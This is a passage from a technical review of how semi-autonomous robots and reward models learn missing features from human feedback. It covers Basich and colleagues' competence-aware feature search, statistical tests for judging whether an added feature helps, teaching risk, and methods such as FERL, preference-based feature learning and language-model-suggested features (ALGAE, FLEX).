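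The same team tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a space with push and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed help at a pull door. After adding door type as a feature, it avoided that door and went through a push door, but then tried a different pull door because it had not yet learned whether the restriction applied to all pull doors or just the first one. After another refusal, it took a longer route with only push doors. The test shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but three routes in one small space are little evidence of its reliability.

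For their 2022 paper, Basich and colleagues simulated a self-driving car on a map based on the area around Amherst, Massachusetts, and on a road with an obstacle in its lane. They wrote rules for three types of driver:

- The cautious driver takes over in bad conditions, such as snow at night.
- The conscientious driver takes over when the car is holding up the vehicle behind it.
- The rushed driver takes over when the car waits too long.

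The unused features also included some that none of these drivers cared about, such as whether there was a vehicle to the car's left. On the map, the algorithm added only features that the particular driver used. On the blocked road, the car reached level-optimality at or near 100% in the states it visited, after fewer than 50 feedback signals.

Without the search, the car on the blocked road learned to hand over control in a large share of states, including many where the driver would have let it continue. Once it did, it received no more feedback and could not discover its mistake. A feature search depends on the same feedback, so it must find the missing feature before the system stops driving in those states.

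All the feedback in these driving experiments came from written rules plus random noise. Permission to drive unsupervised was also simulated, and the system gained it when the estimated chance of an override fell below 15% on the map, or 5% on the blocked road. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a rule the researchers wrote using features they had made available, but not how often real supervisors follow such rules.

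### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Basich and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, no state is indiscriminate after some point. The robot must be able to measure every feature the person uses, and it must keep encountering every combination of state and action. The person must be consistent, the feedback profile's probabilities must converge as data accumulate, and the slack must be positive.

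The proof has two cases. If the feature set already contains every feature the person uses, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and eventually no state is uncertain. If some state remains uncertain, the set must be missing at least one of those features, and adding some group of the missing features would improve the predictions. Each addition leaves fewer features to find, so the process must end.

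However, the proof assumes that the algorithm will add such a group. The acceptance rule may reject a feature that matters only in a rare state, no matter how much data the robot collects, and that state would then stay uncertain. The theorem holds only if the search considers large enough groups of features and accepts small enough improvements.

It also doesn't guarantee that the robot will find the features the person uses, because the search would also end if the robot found other features that predict the feedback equally well.

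The algorithm assumes that every feature is available, but the main campus experiment breaks this assumption because the robot can't measure pedestrian numbers. The experiment still succeeded because the time of day predicted those numbers well enough. In 2020, Basich and colleagues warned that such substitutes may cause errors where the correlation doesn't hold. For instance, a robot that had learned the busy hours on weekdays might misjudge a crosswalk on a public holiday.

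The theorem assumes one supervisor whose standards never change. But people often become more lenient as they learn what a robot can do. If a person refused a door in March and approved the same door in June, the inconsistency would look like a missing feature. Basich and colleagues simulated a person whose consistency started at 60% and rose by 10 points after each trip. The car learned the right levels about as quickly as it did with a person who was 90% consistent from the start. With a person who stayed at 80%, it needed about twice as much feedback. The car already had the right features in these runs, so they don't show how changing standards would affect the search for missing ones.

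Two of the original researchers later dropped the assumption of a single supervisor in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023). In the new model, feedback depends on who is on duty and on that person's condition, such as tiredness. In one example, a robot may get help from an expert, who can steer it safely across ice, or from an apprentice, who can't. The original system can't tell them apart, so it always heads for the less valuable destination, even when an expert is available. The new model assumes that the system can observe each operator's condition.

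Feedback can also look inconsistent because of its timing. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, considers people who respond to what they expect the system to do next. A driver may brake on a clear road because the car seems about to turn into a busy one. If the algorithm records the braking as feedback on the clear road, it may search there for a missing feature and find nothing useful.

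The algorithm can miss features if the robot doesn't keep visiting every state. In one of the 2020 experiments, the robot made the same delivery every time, crossed only one crosswalk, and failed to add any of the missing crosswalk features. Visibility at a given crosswalk never changed in this simulation, so it couldn't explain any variation in the supervisor's answers there. The robot didn't need to know visibility to predict feedback on its usual route, but it would have on a new one.

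The feature search still helped on that fixed route, because the robot could learn about doors. Without the search, the robot used the right level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited. Basich and colleagues report that this was more than 40 percentage points lower than with the search, and that the robot without the search took over 100 more feedback signals.

### Overrides by two real drivers

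Basich and colleagues also had some data from real people. Two safety drivers had ridden in a prototype self-driving car and could take over by braking or accelerating. For each driver, the researchers calculated the correlation between three types of override and eleven features that the car's system already used. The table below gives five of the eleven, which the paper identifies only by number:

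| Feature | Driver 1, type 1 | Driver 1, type 2 | Driver 1, type 3 | Driver 2, type 1 | Driver 2, type 2 | Driver 2, type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | −0.146 | −0.055 | 0.222 | 0.255 | −0.410 |
| 3 | −0.399 | 0.267 | 0.220 | −0.212 | −0.197 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −0.335 | −0.103 | 0.384 | −0.170 | −0.313 |
| 5 | −0.379 | 0.257 | 0.205 | −0.372 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| 11 | 0.175 | −0.059 | −0.168 | 0.325 | 0.295 | −0.549 |

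Basich and colleagues write that no feature had a correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction. This is true for the first driver, but the second has correlations of −0.410 and −0.549. Even the stronger of these accounts for only about 30% of the variation in that type of override, so no single feature comes close to explaining the overrides.

The researchers also conclude that feedback varies significantly between people, so no single feedback model fits everyone. The two drivers do differ on some features, such as feature 3, which correlates positively with the second type of override for one driver and negatively for the other. But their figures for features 4 and 5 are nearly identical for the first type. The table doesn't give the number of overrides, so it's hard to tell which differences are due to chance. Features 7 and 8 also have exactly the same three values for the second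 driver but different values for the first, which may be a copying error.

Basich and colleagues take the weak correlations as a sign that experts had failed to identify everything the drivers cared about. They may well be right, but the correlations are weak evidence because each one involves only one feature. The existing features might predict the overrides well in combination, as heading and time of day do on the one-way path. A better test would be to train a predictor on all eleven features and see whether the overrides still looked random.

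It's also unclear whether the table shows when drivers took over. For each driver, the three correlations in every row fit the same linear equation, apart from rounding, as they would if every record belonged to exactly one of three categories. If all three categories are overrides, as the paper's description suggests, the data contain no cases in which the driver let the car continue. The correlations would then show which kind of override a driver chose, but a competence-aware system needs to predict whether the driver will override at all.

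## Deciding whether an added feature set is justified

The campus robot keeps a new feature if it raises the Matthews coefficient by at least 0.05. A fixed minimum like this is the simplest acceptance criterion, and developers can also apply one to held-out accuracy or log loss. It filters out gains too small to matter, but it doesn't account for chance. A two-point gain in accuracy is almost certainly real on 200,000 test examples, but on 200 it is only four more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Basich and colleagues intended their acceptance step to let designers add their own requirements.

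### Comparing two predictors on the same examples

When the old and new predictors judge the same held-out examples, the only informative ones for comparing accuracy are those that one predictor gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for such data, uses only these. If the new predictor alone is right on $b$ examples and the old one alone on $c$, the test statistic is

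$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

McNemar's test compares $b$, the number of test examples that only the predictor with the added features gets right, with $c$, the number that only the predictor without them gets right. If the predictors are equally accurate, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With $b = 60$ and $c = 40$, it is 4, so the gain is just significant at the 5% level.

Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets discards information. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that the formula for separate test sets typically required about twice as many examples as the paired formula.

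The paired formula also shows how large a test set has to be. Let $D$ be the share of examples on which exactly one predictor is right, and $\delta$ the true gain in accuracy. For a test at 5% significance with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the required number of examples is

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose the predictors differ in correctness on 10% of comparisons and the new feature adds one percentage point of accuracy. Then only the new predictor is right on 5.5% of comparisons, and only the old one is right on 4.5%. The formula gives $7.85 \times 0.0999 / 0.0001$, or about 7,840 comparisons. A two-point gain would require about 1,950. A 5.8-point gain, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would require about 460, even if the predictors differed in correctness on 20% of comparisons.

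Small test sets also exaggerate the gains they detect. Card and colleagues simulated a two-point gain between models that disagreed on 10% of examples. With 500 examples, the test detected the gain only about a quarter of the time, and the detected gains were on average 1.9 times as large as the true one. With 2,000 examples, the test detected it nearly 80% of the time, and the detected gains were on average only 1.1 times as large.

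McNemar's test can't detect a feature that improves the predicted probabilities without changing which answer is predicted to be most likely. To detect this kind of improvement, developers can subtract the log loss with the feature from the log loss without it on each example, then test whether the average difference is above zero.

### Tests and penalties that need no held-out data

Some criteria use only the data that trained the predictor. They are based on the log-likelihood $\ell$, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the predictor assigned to the actual feedback. Even a useless feature usually raises $\ell$ slightly, so a new feature meets these criteria only if it raises $\ell$ by more than a useless one typically would.

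The likelihood-ratio test applies to nested models, where the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. It compares $2(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$ with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. For one extra parameter at 5% significance, the threshold is again 3.84, so the total log-likelihood must rise by at least 1.92 nats.

Medical statisticians have disputed whether the likelihood-ratio test is better than directly comparing accuracy, which they usually measure by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. In *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) simulated 500 patients and an informative new marker. In one setting, the likelihood-ratio test detected the marker in 59.5% of runs, while a common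 test of the AUC detected it in 9.6%. In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (2013), Chen, Samuelson and colleagues reply that the simulations misused the AUC test. Vickers and colleagues had computed each AUC on the same patients they used to fit the model, and they themselves suspected that this was a cause of the AUC test's poor result. The simulations are therefore better evidence against reusing training data to compute the AUC than against the AUC itself.

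The likelihood-ratio test can detect only effects that the larger model can express. With enough data, features whose effects are too small to be worth including will also pass the test.

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, instead subtract a penalty for each parameter. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, give them as

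$$\text{AIC} = -2\ell + 2d, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ell + d \log n.$$

The developer picks the model with the lower AIC or BIC. AIC estimates the loss on new data. Fitting $d$ parameters to $n$ examples has an estimation cost of $d/(2n)$ nats per example and also makes the training loss too low by the same amount, so AIC's penalty is $d/n$ nats per example. BIC is designed to identify the smallest true model, and its total penalty grows with the amount of data.

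AIC and BIC can disagree about a useful feature. For example, the six-valued feature that adds 50 parameters and is worth 0.01 nats per example improves prediction once there are more than 2,500 examples. With 10,000 examples, it should raise the log-likelihood by about 125 nats, of which 100 come from real information and 25 from fitting noise. AIC requires a rise of 50 nats, so the feature passes. BIC requires 230, so the feature fails, and it would continue to fail until there were about 23,000 examples.

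However, AIC accepts more useless features than BIC. *Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies* (2015) puts AIC's chance of accepting one useless parameter at 15.7% in large samples. Under BIC, the chance would be about 0.2% with 10,000 examples, and it keeps falling as data accumulate. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites a proof that no method can fully combine the strengths of both. AIC is the natural choice for improving predictions, while BIC is better suited to finding out what the supervisor cares about.

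AIC and BIC do not suit a reward model with billions of parameters. *High-dimensional regression with unknown variance* (2011) warns that both can select models that overfit badly when there are more parameters than examples. Developers of such reward models need to use held-out data to test whether the added features improve prediction of human feedback.

### Usable information

Developers could more directly test whether the feedback depends on the new feature once the old ones are known. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions if the old features are continuous, such as distances. Any test that keeps false positives to 5% under every possible distribution will detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time. If the old features take only a few values, developers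 can avoid the problem by testing within each combination of values and pooling the results. For continuous features, *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) shows that a test becomes possible if small changes in them can't cause large changes in the distributions of the other variables.

Another solution is to restrict the models. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ as the lowest expected log loss that any model in a chosen class $\mathcal V$ can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend this to a new input $Z$:

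$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, Z).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible model, this is the ordinary conditional mutual information. Developers can estimate either quantity by comparing held-out losses with and without the new feature, but the predictor that uses the new feature must also use the old ones. Otherwise, a new feature that explains only the cases the old ones can't would look worse than the old ones.

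Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Similarly, a count of an answer's headings can help a small reward model that can't reliably compute the count from the text.

The result depends on the model class. On the one-way path, heading and time of day provide no usable information to a model that only adds weighted features, but one bit to a model that can also multiply them. The sensible class is therefore the one developers intend to deploy. Xu and colleagues warn that a class can be too simple to capture the relationship or so complex that it overfits.

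They also bound the error when the loss is measured on the training data. With 10,000 examples and no predicted probability below 5%, the bound allows an error of 0.15 nats at 90% confidence, even without the term for the complexity of the class. That is 15 times the reduction in loss from the six-valued feature, so the bound is too loose to show whether such a feature helps.

### The best of many feature sets

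All these criteria become unreliable when a developer tries many feature sets and reports only the best. If 20 useless features each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The measured gain of the best one is also inflated. Suppose the models with and without a useless feature disagree on 10% of 1,000 test examples. The measured gain then has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the best of 100 such features would appear to add about 2.5 points.

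Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this problem with random data whose features had no connection to the outcome. They chose each classifier's settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. The error they measured for the chosen settings was too low because they had used the same tests to choose those settings. According to *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, this bias can be especially large with many settings and fewer than a few hundred examples.

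The remedy is to train the candidates on one part of the data, choose between them on a second, and test only the winner on a third. If developers change the features after seeing the test result, they need a new test set. To detect a one-point gain, the test set needs the 7,840 comparisons calculated above. When data are scarce, Varma and Simon recommend nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search in each round and tests the winner on data that the search did not use.

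Basich and colleagues' algorithm splits its data into only two parts, so a robot that compares several candidates will tend to overestimate the gain from the one it selects. Their 2020 experiments avoided much of this bias because only one candidate reached the comparison stage in each round.

Developers who want to report every comparison can make the threshold for each one stricter. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this with Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive across the set.

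### Rare states and costly errors

Average accuracy can hide the value of a feature that matters in only a few dangerous states. Suppose the campus robot's test data contain 1,000 crossings, 20 of them at blind corners. Without visibility as a feature, the robot predicts approval at all 20, but the supervisor refuses 10 of them. With visibility, it predicts all 20 correctly, but the extra parameters cause it to wrongly predict refusal at 12 more ordinary crossings. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, so a rule based on overall accuracy would reject the feature.

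The verdict changes if the errors are not equally serious. A needless question at an ordinary crossing wastes a little of the supervisor's time, while a missed refusal could put the robot in front of a car. If the penalty is 10 points for a missed refusal and 1 point for a needless question, adding visibility removes 100 penalty points and adds 12. The feature is worth adding as long as a missed refusal is more than 1.2 times as serious as a needless question. Vickers and colleagues similarly recommend that, after the statistical tests, researchers examine how a new marker would affect decisions.

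Scoring the blind corners separately also shows the benefit. All 10 changed predictions there are improvements, and if the two predictors were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur only 0.2% of the time. That is convincing if the developer chose blind corners in advance. If they had searched 50 kinds of location for one where the feature helped, a simple correction would divide the 5% significance threshold by 50, and the result would not meet the new threshold of 0.1%.

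Both methods depend on very few cases. Ten crossings account for almost all of the difference in cost, so one mislabelled refusal would noticeably change that difference. Developers can collect more test cases from dangerous states, then weight them by how often those states occur in practice.

### Splitting by person, place or time

A random split measures how well a predictor works on more data from the same source. If the predictor has to work for new people, developers should put all of each person's feedback on one side of the split. Otherwise, a rater's ID number can look like an excellent feature even though it is useless for raters the model has never seen.

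The same applies to places. In the simulated building where door colour always matched door size, a random split would make colour look as good as size, but testing in another building could expose the difference. When conditions or standards change over time, developers should train on earlier data and test on later data. The stroke study *Clinical severity predominates over routine inflammatory and metabolic biomarkers* trained on 593 earlier patients and tested on 254 later ones. Adding three blood measurements raised the AUC on the later patients from 0.801 to 0.818, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 27 of the later patients had the outcome, so a modest benefit is still possible.

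Grouped data also contain less information than their size suggests. Suppose 100 raters supply the 7,840 comparisons, and the gains on any two comparisons by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The data are then equivalent to only about 1,600 independent comparisons. Kotawala examined nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of language models and found that four of the gaps were too small for the test set to detect reliably. Correcting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to six. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the standard error when the data are both paired and grouped.

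A robot that will work with one supervisor in one building doesn't need to pass a test on other people or places, but it may still need a test on later data.

### Teaching risk

The criteria so far measure how well a feature predicts feedback. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) instead measure how much worse a system could behave without that feature. They study a learner that watches a teacher and tries to match the teacher's behaviour on the features the learner can see.

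In the simplest example, five cells in a row have rewards that rise from left to right. The teacher goes to the right end, but the learner can observe only whether a cell is the middle one. A learner that goes to the left end matches the teacher perfectly on that feature but gets the lowest rewards.

Let $w^*$ be the true weights of the features, scaled to have length 1, and let the matrix $A$ describe what the learner observes. The teaching risk is

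$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{\substack{Av = 0 \\ \|v\| \le 1}} \langle w^*, v \rangle.$$

Here $v$ is a feature change that the learner can't detect, and $\langle w^*, v \rangle$ is its effect on the true reward. The risk is therefore the largest effect that an undetectable change of length 1 can have. It ranges from 0, when the learner can detect everything that matters, to 1, when it can detect nothing that matters.

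Suppose a delivery robot's true reward is 0.6 for each package delivered and −0.8 for each door damaged.

| What the robot observes | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Deliveries only | 0.8 |
| Damage only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 |

If the designer can add only one feature, damage is the better choice because it leaves the lower risk, $\rho$. Haug and colleagues prove that when the learner matches the teacher exactly on the observed features, the loss in reward is at most $\rho$ times the distance between their total feature values. For example, a teacher delivers 10 packages without damage, and a robot that observes only deliveries also delivers 10 but damages 5 doors. The loss is $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, which equals the bound.

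One algorithm repeatedly adds whichever available feature lowers the risk most. In simulated grids with 70 candidate features, it did significantly better than adding features at random. It did almost as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate.

The criterion assigns no value to a feature, such as door colour, that predicts the supervisor's answers but has no weight in the true reward. Applying it requires the designer to know those true weights, but a designer who knew them exactly could give them to the robot directly. In practice, the designer would have to use rough estimates of what matters. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, and the ranking depends on the units of each feature. The bound is pessimistic, since learners in the experiments often performed well despite a fairly high risk.

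### Costs outside the statistics

A feature has to be available whenever the system makes a prediction, not just during training. This may mean buying and maintaining another sensor for a robot, or asking raters more questions for a chatbot. If the blind-corner feature saves 88 points per 1,000 crossings, a designer can compare that saving with the price of a visibility sensor over the robot's working life.

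Loss of privacy is harder to quantify. Data on a user's health or income might improve predictions, but the developer would have to collect it, store it securely and justify using it, and the user may refuse to provide it. Developers may reasonably exclude some information however much it improves accuracy.

Adding features also gives the campus robot more states to plan for. Door size has three values and the opening mechanism has two, so adding both can turn 1,000 states into 6,000. With four levels of autonomy per state, the total rises from 4,000 to 24,000. Basich and colleagues' acceptance rule does not account for this growth, so a feature that improves accuracy only slightly can pass even if it makes planning much slower.

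## Features that people teach or that the model learns

The campus robot can find a missing feature only if a designer has already put it on the list of unused features, but people may care about something nobody listed. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table, and its owner pushes the arm down because they want cups kept low. If the arm's only features are the cup's tilt and the cup's distance from a laptop, no weighting of them explains the push.

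### Noticing the gap from a push

To detect such gaps, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* estimates the reliability coefficient $\beta$ together with the reward weights. The estimate stays low if no set of weights explains the person's input well. The paper warns that a robot may still explain a push fairly well with the wrong features and treat the rest as noise. This is more likely when the robot can represent many different rewards, and the robot then needs much more input to detect the gap.

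For pushes, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use a quick estimate:

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2 - \|a_H^*\|^2}$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's push, and $a_H^*$ is the most efficient push that would have changed the robot's known features in the same way. Pushing the cup straight down hardly changes its tilt or its distance from the laptop, so a tiny push would have had the same effect on those features. If the actual push has a squared size of 9 and the efficient push has a squared size of 1, the estimate is an eighth of what it would be if the efficient push had a squared size of 8. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

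One push is enough to trigger this request, whereas the campus robot needs repeated, contradictory answers about the same kind of state. However, a clumsy push can also give a low estimate.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

People are bad at putting exact numbers on their preferences, so in Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), Bobu and colleagues have them guide the robot arm instead. The person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, and each recorded movement is called a feature trace. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the cup above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in several directions and from different heights.

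A small neural network then learns a function $\varphi$ that converts the robot's raw state, such as the positions of its joints and nearby objects, into a value for the feature. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log \sigma\big(\varphi(s) - \varphi(s')\big) - \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \Big[\log \sigma\big(\varphi(s) - \varphi(s')\big) + \log \sigma\big(\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)\big)\Big].$$

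The first sum covers pairs of states from the same trace, where $s$ came before $s'$ and should have the higher value. It applies the Bradley–Terry penalty to a feature instead of a reward. The second sum covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces. It pushes all the starts towards one value and all the ends towards another. Without it, each trace could have its own scale. A pair in the second sum adds 1.39 to the bracketed penalty if the values are equal and 2.25 if they differ by two points. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights this sum.

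A few traces produce many training pairs. Ten traces of 31 states each give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones, although many of the ordered pairs carry nearly the same information.

The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain. It calculates how the push would change the features along the planned movement and adjusts the weight of the feature that changes most, which should now be the new one. It then plans a new movement.

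Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real robot arm, comparing the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 sampled states. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and closeness to a laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more. The network also learned poorly when its input included both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only one kind of input at a time, which requires knowing in advance what kind of feature is missing.

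### Comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. In deep inverse reinforcement learning, a neural network learns the reward from the raw state, so it must also learn the features.

Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. FERL received up to ten traces plus a correction. The deep network received the known features and up to ten full demonstrations, each with about twice as many states as a trace. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. It improved with more traces, but the deep network's reward did not consistently improve with more demonstrations. With ten recordings each, FERL also produced better movements between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

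The advantage was less clear when the robot started with no features. For a reward with three features, FERL used up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while the deep network used 30 demonstrations. FERL learned more accurate rewards overall, but the difference in movement quality was significant only after the researchers excluded the easiest task, which had one feature.

In a user study, 12 novices with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, using ten traces for each. Their features were far closer to the true ones than random functions were, and not significantly worse than those the researchers taught in the same simulator. When the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' version still led to a better reward than the one the deep network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. When the whole reward depended on features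 taught by novices, FERL had no significant advantage. Errors in several features probably add up, so FERL looks more useful for adding one missing feature than for building a whole feature set.

### Learning an extra feature from choices

A network can also learn a missing feature from ordinary comparisons. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* with 15 licensed drivers, who chose between pairs of simulated trajectories for a car near another vehicle. The original reward model had four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding collisions. The researchers added a fifth, the output of a small network trained separately for each driver.

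Each driver answered 100 questions. The researchers used 70 to train the network and 30 to help select among 40 training runs. They then tested the five best runs on 75 further questions that were the same for every driver.

Accuracy on the test questions rose for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The paper shows each driver's accuracy before and after only in a bar chart. If the 2% and 21% are percentage points, the smallest gain is one or two more correct answers and the largest is about 16. If the feature made no difference, 14 or more of the 15 drivers would improve by chance in only about one in 2,000 studies. Training also readjusted the weights on the four original features, which may account for part of the gain.

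The exception, driver 3, already had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features. With the fifth feature, driver 3 was also the only one whose best trajectory the researchers didn't describe as safe. A simple rule that rejected features with no gain in held-out accuracy would have rejected the fifth feature for driver 3.

The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other vehicle. Most of this information was already in the hand-coded features, so the network mainly learned a better way to combine it. The inputs didn't show whether the other vehicle was ahead or behind. When the researchers added an input that helped to distinguish the two, the network for driver 1 learned a preference for being in front.

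With only the four hand-coded features, nearly all the drivers' optimal trajectories looked the same. Adding the learned fifth feature made them differ between drivers, as you would expect if it captured personal style, but nobody asked the drivers whether they preferred the new trajectories. The test questions also used only trajectories optimised for some weighting of the original four features, so they provide little evidence of how well the model predicts reactions to trajectories that the fifth feature favours.

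### Asking people which features mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which option they prefer and why. In their main task, people choose between two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. They also say which mushroom is better on each feature and describe in words what decided their choice.

The reward model learns from both the overall choices and the choices about single features, with equal weight on each. The method also treats unmentioned features as irrelevant. If somebody prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one and mentions only colour, the method swaps the weights and adds a new training example in which a heavy green mushroom beats a light red one. If a person names two of the six features, swapping the other four in every combination can turn one answer into 16 examples. This saves a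 lot of questions if the description is complete, but if the person forgot to mention weight, the model learns that weight doesn't matter.

In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to assign a high probability to the best mushroom. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, gave similar results.

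The effect on effort is harder to interpret. People who answered the feature questions without writing descriptions took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. People who answered the questions and wrote descriptions found it no harder to describe their preferences than the comparison-only group did, and they weren't significantly more frustrated. Oddly, the longest set of questions seemed easier than a shorter one, but with 12 people per group this may be chance.

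Participants also received a scoring rule for the mushrooms, so they knew exactly which features mattered, whereas people judging a chatbot have no such rule. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) started with a model based on features of AI responses, then let the effect of those features depend on the reasons people had reported. The model's score went from 65.59 to 65.54, or to 65.53 when people's stated priorities were used instead. Both changes are well within the margin of error, so asking for reasons may help much less when people have to work out for themselves which features matter.

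### Telling people what remains ambiguous

If a person's demonstrations pass a laptop at widely varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on keeping a cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for this kind of variation. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then compares each remaining feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't matter. Finally, it names the ambiguous features and asks for new demonstrations.

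Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. They gave new demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current best attempt, and after the robot named the ambiguous feature. People reported attending to that feature in 23 of 24 tasks when the robot named it, compared with 15 after watching the robot's attempt.

Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. The reward fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. These effects are small and depend on how the robot used the demonstrations. After a person named a feature, the robot treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. Without this weighting, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences were no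 longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly because the robot can then interpret what the person does next.

Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants liked that condition best. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the ambiguous ones, and picks the questions that are most informative about the ambiguous ones. In simulation, this gave 13.0% more reward than standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten.

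In the follow-up, which also had 12 participants, both the better-chosen questions and the explanations improved the learned reward. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of ambiguous features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could detect them itself. The physical demand score was 3.8, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had physically guided an arm.

Explanations can also be too narrow. In simulations with one ambiguous feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined after more questions. If people judge only by distance from the laptop, the model can't learn from their answers how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright.

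### Features proposed by language models

Language models can suggest features from general knowledge about what people tend to want. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduced a method called ALGAE that works in a loop:

1. The robot plans the best movement under its current reward.
2. A language model compares this with the person's demonstration and names a feature that could explain the difference.
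3. The language model writes code to compute the feature.
4. The robot refits its reward and checks whether its new movement matches the demonstration.

In the simulations, the final check compared the movements on the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't have. The researchers suggest that a person could judge the match instead.

ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which edits the feature set after a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX can add a feature for distance from the laptop, generalise that feature to all electronics, and remove a feature for an irrelevant bowl. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

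The researchers tested FLEX in small grid worlds where the robot had to avoid hazards. The table gives the average reward in four of the seven scenarios, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst:

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Remove from a full list | One unstructured request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
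| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, which favours it over methods with only one operation. All the methods used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and a newer model might do better with the unstructured request.

In a 12-person study, participants typed five corrections in a row for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

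FLEX works best for common preferences. For example, generalising from a laptop to all electronics is sensible for most people but wrong for someone who cares only about that laptop. FLEX also relies only on the language model to determine whether the current features explain a correction, and it doesn't check on held-out feedback whether a new feature improves prediction. A plausible but useless feature could therefore stay in the set until a later correction leads the model to remove it.

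### What the methods require and what the studies measured

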